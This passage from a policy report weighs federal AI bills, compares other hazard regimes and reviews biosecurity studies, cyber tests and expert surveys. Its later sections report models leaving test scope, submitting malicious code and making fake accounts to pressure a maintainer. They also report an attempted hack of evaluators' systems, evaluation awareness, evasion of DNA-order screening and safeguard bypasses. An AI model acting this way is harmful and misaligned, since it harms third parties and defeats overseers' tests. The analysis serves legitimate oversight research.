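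Many objectors want federal rules on catastrophic risk but not exclusive ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked Congress to require government safety standards and independent audits, and to let states go further. The entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, likewise wants a federal minimum for existential, national security and cross-border risks, with states free to add to it. Weinberg reasons that independent regulators working in parallel will address problems that a single regulator would miss. California's SB 53 gives some support to this view, because federal drafters borrowed its definitions after the state had tried them.

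Earlier attempts at preemption made these groups more suspicious. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Reject Effort To Block States from Regulating AI*. LawAI called the ban unprecedented because it would have displaced a very broad category of state law and replaced it with nothing. A Lawfare article opposing the ban argued that it probably also violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. The practical objection, that nothing would have replaced the state laws, is stronger because courts give Congress wide authority over products sold across state lines. Some opposition also comes from the right. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called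 preemption a "non-starter", as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

The division between federal and state authority should depend on the power involved. Exclusive federal control makes sense for licences and emergency orders, because contradictory decisions about the same model would be unworkable. A federal minimum seems enough for incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection, since a company can satisfy several states by following the strictest state's rules. The current division of authority can remain for consumer law.

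### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 18 September |
| Cantwell's framework | A framework; public by early October |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |
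| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate |

In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described senators' talks on a compromise that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would revive, at the federal level, the kind of duty that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. In the same week, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

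Three months later, the main new bills had dropped preemption of stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may not last, because a bill needs votes from members who want one national standard, and preemption is the most valuable concession the sponsors can offer them.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills waiting in committee. Any that haven't passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law in March 2027, those measures would not apply until September 2028.

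## How other dangerous industries are classified

The bills in Congress would have officials license AI models, register developers and place evaluators inside companies. American regulators have decades of experience with similar measures for deadly pathogens, nuclear technology and large financial firms. Each regime covers a class defined by its potential for large-scale harm, but the regimes differ in who decides what belongs in that class and how anyone can object.

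| | Pathogens | Nuclear technology | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | Health and agriculture departments | Energy Department for weapons information; Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors | Financial Stability Oversight Council |
| Test | Severity, contagiousness, available treatment | Subject of the information; safety of the plant | Threat to the country's financial stability |
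| Consequence | Registration, vetting, inspection | Secrecy for one, a licence for the other | Federal Reserve supervision |
| Challenge | Written appeal to the department | For reactors, a public hearing and then a court | Hearing before the council, then a court |

### A list of pathogens

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No law stopped him from owning them, so he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the case led Congress to order a list of "select agents" in 1996. In compiling it, the health department had to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped lead the committee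 that designed the system.

The original US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins covered only laboratories that sent or received a listed agent. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had not sent or received samples since 1997 did not have to register. Congress then extended the rules to any laboratory that possessed a listed agent. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for models that no company has yet put on the market.

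Anyone who handles a listed agent needs a security clearance. The law bars several groups, including people with convictions for serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most visitors from countries the government considers sponsors of terrorism. These criteria are easy to check but crude, much like a compute threshold. They exclude a scientist who was committed to a psychiatric hospital for a month 30 years ago, even though she may be no danger to anyone.

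Federal rules in the eCFR give a laboratory 30 days to appeal the loss of its registration and a person 180 days to appeal a refusal of access. Both appeals go in writing to the health secretary, whose department made the decision. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had also set up an appeals process for people who dispute a "restricted person" label.

The Federal Select Agent Program's recent record looks good. It reports that it carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organisations were registered. Laboratories reported no thefts and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The programme refused access to 18 people and revoked no registrations. About 13% of the registered organisations belonged to the federal government, so federal laboratories follow these rules too, unlike intelligence services under the AI Act.

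But a year without a revocation could mean that laboratories behaved well or that regulators were reluctant to use such a drastic penalty. An internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, found that the agency had few enforcement options and could not easily match them to the seriousness of a violation. Vetting also has limits. The FBI concluded that an army scientist with authorised access sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before trial.

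Critics complain that lists fall behind science. The health department must review its list at least every two years, but it added the SARS virus only in 2012, nine years after scientists identified it. A list of named organisms is also of little use for regulating a new one that someone designs.

The other main criticism is that the rules burden research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. CMU Portugal reports that the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell by a factor of roughly two to five. Morse warns that the rules alone may not explain the change. The government also spent heavily on the field after 2001, and new laboratories take years to publish. Even a smaller effect would matter, because the same research produces vaccines against the listed diseases.

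The number of registered organisations has fallen too, from more than 400 at the end of 2012. That leaves fewer places to steal a pathogen from, but some laboratories may have given up useful work, and the figures can't show which effect is larger.

### Secret bombs and public reactors

US law regulates nuclear weapons information and civilian reactors very differently, though both rely on the same physics. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about designing weapons or producing material for them secret unless the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule applies no matter who worked it out. Since 1954, the same law has also let private companies run reactors under licence.

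Reactor licensing is largely public. A company files an application, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its safety review, and people whose interests the plant would affect can ask for a hearing and later challenge the decision in a federal appeals court. The commission keeps some details secret, such as how guards protect a plant, but neighbours can still read the rules the plant must meet.

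The Atomic Energy Commission originally made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the agency was too close to the industry to regulate it strictly. In 1974, Congress split the agency, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons work to what later became the Energy Department. The National Security Agency has a similar conflict of interest under Order 14409.

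Secrecy has been harder to maintain than licensing. In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A government can delay the spread of a specific design, but it can't easily suppress a principle that outsiders can work out. The same is probably true of AI training methods.

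The public licensing system for nuclear reactors is slow. The company that built the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and began commercial operation of the first reactor in 2023. Most of that time was spent on construction, but several generations of AI models would be released during the four years of review alone.

The best feature of nuclear regulation may be how regulators learn from incidents. Ortega cites a Connecticut plant that notified the commission in 2024 after a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the law required a report because the structure would have mattered in one. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission stationed at least two inspectors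 at every plant.

### Designating financial firms

Finance offers the closest parallel to labelling individual AI models or developers. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the heads of federal financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank company, such as an insurer, as systemically important only if it finds that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability (Federal Register notice, 2026). At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must agree.

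The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company and can set stricter standards for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the company gets a hearing before the designation becomes final and has 30 days afterwards to sue, and the council must reconsider each designation every year. The court can consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the government.

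The insurer MetLife won anyway. It learned in July 2013 that it was under review, after two earlier stages that the council had kept entirely internal. Its representatives met the council's staff 12 times and handed over more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014, the council voted 9 to 1 to designate it. Judge Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cancelled the designation for two reasons:

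- The council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, and had defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the economy.
- The council had counted the benefits of designation but refused to consider the cost to MetLife.

MetLife could make its main argument only because the council had published its criteria. A developer would struggle to make a similar argument under Order 14409, whose threshold is classified. Published criteria protect companies, so officials have a reason not to publish any.

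The council designated three other companies, AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, and had released all of them by 2018. GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can change behaviour. Before its release, it disposed of $272 billion in assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%. Prudential's assets, by contrast, grew while it was designated. The council published its reasons for releasing Prudential, but redacted so much that outsiders could hardly judge them.

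None of the four designated companies ever faced the stricter standards, because the Federal Reserve proposed them but never finalized them. The Congressional Research Service suggests several reasons why the system failed politically: so few companies were designated that each could plausibly complain that its rivals had been left out, the process was slow, and the Federal Reserve struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers.

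The council had more success with eight payment and clearing systems, which move money and settle trades. It designated all eight in 2012, and they were still designated in late 2025. They kept their existing regulators, their new duties resembled the old ones, and they gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. A special category seems to last longer when its duties suit the business and designation brings some benefit. Lawmakers could apply this to AI by offering designated developers government help in protecting their model weights.

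For other companies, the council's approach has changed with nearly every administration:

| Guidance | Approach to designation |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Screen companies by size, debt and similar measures, then investigate the likeliest |
| 2019 | Regulate risky activities first; designate only after weighing costs and benefits and the likelihood of distress |
| 2023 | Drop those hurdles |
| 2026 (proposed) | Restore them, and require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy |

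The council had not finalized its latest proposal by early autumn. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting reported that members heard a summary of public comments and would keep working on the guidance. An account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026), lists no vote on the proposal, so the 2023 version still applied at the end of September. Inspectors general had just audited the process under that version while the council was preparing to replace it, in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

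Regulating risky activities before designating individual companies resembles regulating uses of AI instead of models. This has some appeal because a rule on an activity applies to every company that engages in it. But the council can only recommend such rules to other agencies, and the Congressional Research Service counts almost none adopted since 2019. The council also has not designated any company since 2014. Perhaps no company has needed designation, although the largest ones have mostly grown. A law that makes designation a last resort should therefore require someone to act on the earlier steps.

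### An incident regime for AI

Ortega, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, combines parts of these systems in the 2025 proposal for a national security incident regime. It works like this:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a set of claims with evidence for each. One claim might be that the model doesn't help a novice find flaws in software.
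2. After release, any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident.
3. The developer tells a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
5. The agency can then investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and order all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

The deadline has precedents. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. The last step follows the example of aviation, where regulators required stronger cockpit doors on all airliners after the September 2001 attacks.

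Ortega illustrates the regime with an attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed in its security case that the model's safeguards would resist circumvention, so the discovery counts as an incident, and the developer reports it six hours later. The agency warns the grid and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins an investigation, identifies how the attacker got around the safeguards, and requires developers to test future models against that method.

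This report is due even if nobody has been harmed, so the developer would have to report the $900 million attack in the earlier example if it contradicted any claim in the developer's case. This trigger is also clearer than asking whether an event "could plausibly" lead to a disaster, because the developer has already written down what should not happen.

The weakness is that a developer who claims less has less to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a broad claim brings back some of the vagueness that the proposal is meant to remove, and Ortega does not say how much evidence "weakens" such a claim. The regime also starts only at public release, so it would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins by agents that were still being tested, although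 Ortega notes that security cases could also cover internal use.

If the agency reviews cases and later investigates incidents, it will sometimes have to investigate its own mistakes. American aviation avoids this by having the Federal Aviation Administration make the rules and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes. Because the board cannot make rules, it is free to criticise the FAA.

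Ortega justifies the borrowing by arguing that AI, like nuclear power, aviation and pathogen research, could kill thousands of people in a short time. That supports having strong rules, but it is only weak evidence that the same rules would work, because reactors and viruses kill in very different ways. The trigger doesn't depend on the number of deaths. For example, a law could also require the maker of hiring software to claim that it doesn't reject people because of their race, and to report evidence to the contrary.

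### Copies, ordinary users and private expertise

Harris was caught because he had to order his plague bacteria from a supplier, whose staff became suspicious when he telephoned to complain about the delivery. Someone who downloads a published AI model doesn't have to explain themselves to anyone. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, makes a similar point about investment and export controls, which apply to transactions and so miss open-source software that people can use without a transaction.

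Pathogens can multiply too, and a trained microbiologist can isolate some of them from nature. But growing and storing them takes equipment and skill, and a laboratory can check its freezer for missing samples. Registered laboratories reported nine losses in 2024, eight of which were record-keeping errors. A similar check would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to examine who had access to the weights and what data left the network. Registration and inspection can work for AI, but only while the weights remain private.

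Widespread ordinary use is a bigger obstacle to copying the pathogen rules. The pathogen programme had 8,902 active clearances in 2024. A popular model may have millions of users, nearly all of whom want help with ordinary tasks such as writing a cover letter, and vetting them would cost far more than the harm it prevented. Far fewer people need the weights or a version without safeguards, so vetting them could be reasonable. A fivefold increase in costs might be tolerable for a few hundred laboratories, but not for all the hospitals and schools that rely on a model.

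The division between civilian and military nuclear technology also depends on a physical difference that AI lacks. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so an inspector can measure how close the uranium is to weapons grade. With AI, the same model weights can be used to write a cover letter or find a flaw in a power grid. Lawmakers can't split one model between civilian and military tracks, but they can still make the legal decision and the appeal public, as they are for a reactor, and keep the method of attack secret.

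Governments also know less about AI than they knew about nuclear technology when they began to regulate it. Government scientists built the first nuclear bombs, and the CDC runs its own laboratories. Private companies hold most of the expertise in frontier AI, so a regulator is in roughly the position of the Federal Reserve when it had to supervise insurers. MetLife's designation took 17 months from the first notice. A rival only months behind could match a model's abilities well before a review of that length ended.

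Resident inspectors are one remedy, because they learn how a company works before anything goes wrong. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a similar role. Requiring the developer to write the security case also helps, since the agency then has to check an argument instead of building one. The agency still depends on what the developer chooses to disclose, which is why the power to examine the model matters.

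The duty to report near misses is the easiest of these measures to apply to AI. It doesn't restrict ordinary users, and it relies on information the developer already has. It works less well once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't see how people use copies on their own computers and so may have nothing to report.

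## What model tests and expert surveys can show

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so a regulator that wants to classify a model before release needs other evidence. It can test the model or ask experts how dangerous such models are likely to be. Recent studies show roughly how far lawmakers could rely on either.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI helps people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI models and using only ordinary internet search. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one condition, usually on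 a single long task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

For four of the task sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four, but the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have scored higher with the same models.

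Results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, in the summer of 2025. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete, without instruction, tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

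In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously, but they may still have helped somewhat.

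*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on the common view that the novices failed because laboratory work depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach. The paper re-examines participants' notebooks and chat records for one task, choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the manual step could be as high as 41%.

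The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the finding suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models would show a larger effect.

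AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may also need less physical help from people. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA for assembly, and getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. The result on safety checks weakens the argument that governments can control materials instead of models, although suppliers could use the same models to improve their checks.

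A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems a fair reading of 2025 models, but writing the difference into law would be risky because the robot experiments and the notebook analysis both suggest that it is shrinking. Staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked on the computer study and the notebook analysis, and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped to fund the laboratory trial.

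### Attacks that left the test

The gap between a test and real-world use is smaller for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out an entire attack on a computer. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

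AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Because nobody had told the model to do this, the case is better evidence that it can attack on its own than a high score on written questions would be. The model overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%), but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure also covers only one model on one challenge, and it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed or how the model compares with a human hacker.

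In the four security-test incidents mentioned earlier, Anthropic's models did gain access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful attack rate, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. The four cases also do not show how a model would perform against a well-defended power grid.

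Cheating makes test scores harder to interpret. AISI once ran a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The result counted as a failed test, even though the model had attempted a hack. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

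### From a capability to an attack

Chin treats a dangerous capability as a hazard, which does harm only if some event follows, such as the release of a pathogen. Capability tests measure the hazard, but they can't measure how many people want to carry out an attack, whether those people could get the materials, or whether anyone would stop them.

Even a realistic trial differs from a real attack in some of these conditions, and some differences make the task easier while others make it harder. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But they also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, which a real attacker could do. All the participants were novices, so the trial provides no evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

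Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is the right way to learn what a thief could do with stolen model weights, but it may exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do, especially if the safeguards are strong. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

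Caputo and colleagues want capability tests combined with estimates of what malicious groups are able and likely to do. They think governments are better placed than AI companies to make those estimates. Their view is a good reason to involve intelligence agencies in assessing security risks, though a civilian regulator could still make the decisions.

### Small models and old thresholds

A compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties because a developer can calculate the number from its own records, and a model can't cheat on it. The problem is that the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Google's PaLM, from 2022, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from 2024, both answered about 69% of questions correctly on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter (one of the model's learned numbers)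 and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

| | PaLM | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^22 |

The newer model matched the older one with about 1/34 of the compute. If the compute needed for hacking ability fell at the same rate, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 3 × 10^24 two years later. That is below both California's threshold and the EU's presumption at 10^25.

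This comparison is limited because MMLU doesn't test dangerous skills, and a small model may do well on general questions but poorly at carrying out a long attack. Developers also often train small models partly on text from larger models, so someone has to build a larger model first. But the laboratory robot in the *ABC-Bench* experiments ran code from a model in OpenAI's smaller "mini" series, which suggests that useful biological skills are not confined to the largest models.

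A capability threshold can cover a small model as easily as a large one. For a specific danger, a fixed threshold makes more sense than a relative one, although regulators may need to raise it as defences improve. Under a relative threshold, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, a model could leave the class simply because newer models were better, even if it could still attack a power grid. *BioTIER* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis from May that puts open models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. If the best closed model gained that ability in January, open models could match it by May, and nobody could recall them.

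The two kinds of threshold are useful at different times. Caputo and colleagues think developers can forecast most models' abilities reasonably well from compute, data and design, even before training begins. The forecasts are less reliable for models that specialise in fields such as biology and for those that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Caputo and colleagues would use the forecast to assign a provisional tier, so that the developer protects the weights from the start, and then test the model during training, after training and again after release. Retesting matters because new software tools can make an old model more capable. If further research shows that similar older models respond alike, evaluators might save effort by testing one model from each group.

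Under such a system, a small model that nobody expected to be dangerous could still go untested at first. One remedy would be to let the regulator order a test of a model of any size when there is evidence that it has a specific dangerous ability.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 5 of which are truly dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the results would look like this:

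| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not dangerous | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only about 30% of the models this test flags are dangerous, even though most people would call it a fairly good test. The share is low because harmless models are so much more common. If only 1 of the 100 models were dangerous, the share would fall to about 7%.

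A missed model is not always worse than a false alarm, even though a catastrophe is worse than a delay, because the regulator is comparing a small chance of catastrophe with a certain delay. Let M be the expected harm from a dangerous model that the test misses, and F the harm from flagging a harmless one. If flagging a dangerous model prevents all the harm, the test prevents 4M of harm and causes 9.5F, so it is worth using only if M is more than about 2.4 times F.

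In the earlier liability example, a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, so M is $200 million for one year. If a flag leads to extra testing that costs $5 million, the false alarms cost $47.5 million and the test saves $800 million. If a flag instead delays a model's release by 60 days, and each day costs the developer and its customers $20 million, one false alarm costs $1.2 billion, and all the false alarms cost $11.4 billion to save the same $800 million. The delay would be worthwhile only if each dangerous model's expected harm were at least about $2.85 billion, or roughly a 1 in 70 chance of the same disaster.

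So the answer depends mainly on what the label does. A regulator can tolerate many false alarms if a flag only leads to more testing or a duty to report incidents, but it needs much stronger evidence to block a model. It may need less evidence when a developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can undo that.

A second test would help separate the two groups. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 4.2 models would remain flagged, 3.2 of them dangerous. However, the regulator would miss 1.8 dangerous models instead of 1. The errors also might not be independent. A model that hid its ability in the first test could do the same in the second, and a harmless model that looked suspicious to one set of evaluators might look suspicious to another.

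The error rates in this example are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because nobody has a list of which models are dangerous. Evaluators could estimate some of them by training models with a known hidden skill and counting how many the test flags. A regulator could publish these results without revealing the test questions. Without the results, a developer whose model is flagged by a secret test, such as the classified American benchmark, can't tell whether the test is usually right.

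### Sixty-four experts in Australia

Where tests run out, governments ask experts. In 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They rated five AI threats to Australia using the method of Britain's national risk assessment, which scores each threat by likelihood and impact. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives these results:

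| Threat | Rated likely | Significant harm or worse if it happens | Catastrophic harm if it happens | Government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI agents | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Agents exceeding their authority | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

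"Likely" means at least a 55% chance of moderate harm or worse within five years. Moderate harm begins at about 9 deaths or A$20 million in damage, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

Unreliable agents, the threat that most experts thought likely, are the least like a traditional security threat. Such an agent might invent the results of a safety check or make a mistake that its user doesn't notice, and the harm would often be to consumers or commercial interests. The experts rated dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which look most like security matters, as less likely but more severe. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

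The survey found a gap in responsibility for regulating AI. Australia has separate regulators for medical devices and aviation, and each can deal with AI in its own field. But according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. The article also claims that existing regulators have most other AI risks under control. The survey can't support that claim because it asked about only five threats, which did not include unfair hiring or bad medical advice.

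The gap also doesn't clearly support a security category. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) says the survey's report favours an Australian AI Act that would require developers to assess their models' risks and add safeguards before release. A general law could impose those requirements to address both unreliable agents and biological weapons.

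The Strategist also compares the results with Britain's risk assessment and rates loss of control as likely and as serious as a pandemic. This comparison is shaky because the British assessment rates the likelihood of a reasonable worst case, while the Australian experts rated the likelihood of any harm above about nine deaths, a much lower threshold.

### Who the experts are and how often they are right

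A survey's result can depend on which experts take part. Good Ancestors works to improve humanity's long-term future and helps organise a campaign for AI safety. People who think AI risks are exaggerated may be less likely to receive or accept an invitation from such a group. A rough check is to add 30 hypothetical sceptics who all consider existing measures adequate. The share calling those measures inadequate would fall from 93% to about 64% for loss of control, and from 78% to 53% for unreliable agents. Both would still be majorities, so that finding is fairly robust. The likelihood ratings are more fragile, because most experts already doubted that three of the five threats were likely.

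The experts also disagreed strongly about how much harm would follow if humans lost control of an AI system. The median answer was "catastrophic", and 54% expected more than 1,000 deaths or equivalent damage, but about a quarter expected fewer than 41 deaths. These groups would probably want very different laws, and a regulator who saw only the median would not know how divided the experts were.

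Nobody can yet check the Australian forecasts, but another structured survey allows a check on this kind of judgement. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast how many novices would finish the core tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, they expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% with the internet alone to 27%. The trial found no increase, with actual rates of 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

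That question was easier than the Australian one because it concerned a single experiment with a precise definition of success, while the Australian experts had to judge five broad threats over five years. Experts don't always overestimate, though. The trial's designers underestimated how many novices would manage to grow cells, so it would be wrong to halve every expert's estimate of danger as a correction. Lawmakers can reasonably use such surveys to decide which threats to investigate, but they would have little basis for a legal threshold that depended on whether experts put a risk at 18% or 33%.

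### Risk tiers without reliable numbers

In 2025, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Drawing on that meeting, Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where the evidence is good enough, and they think cyberattacks are the best candidate. Companies already report many attacks, and minor attacks with AI will probably come before major ones, so regulators can correct their estimates as they go.

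Where the margin of error is too wide, they recommend sorting models by scenario. Experts agree on harmful scenarios and describe each in detail. A model goes into the highest tier if it could bring about the whole scenario, and into a lower tier if only part of the scenario has appeared. Where scenarios are also impractical, the tiers should depend on capabilities alone.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that an AI system will permanently escape human control, but a regulator could still assign models to tiers based on which steps toward that outcome they have completed in tests. The steps could include leaving a test environment, gaining access to outside systems, copying itself and resisting shutdown. Models have already done the first two during tests. A regulator could put those models in an intermediate tier, with duties to monitor and contain them, without settling whether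 the probability of the final outcome is 1% or 20%. The weakness is that the tiers depend on who writes the scenarios, and they would omit any danger that nobody thought of.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, which moves borderline cases into the stricter tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less certain and where the possible harm is more severe. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes 60% of a set of attack tasks, and the test's margin of error is 10 percentage points. With a buffer of that size, the stricter duties would begin at 50%.

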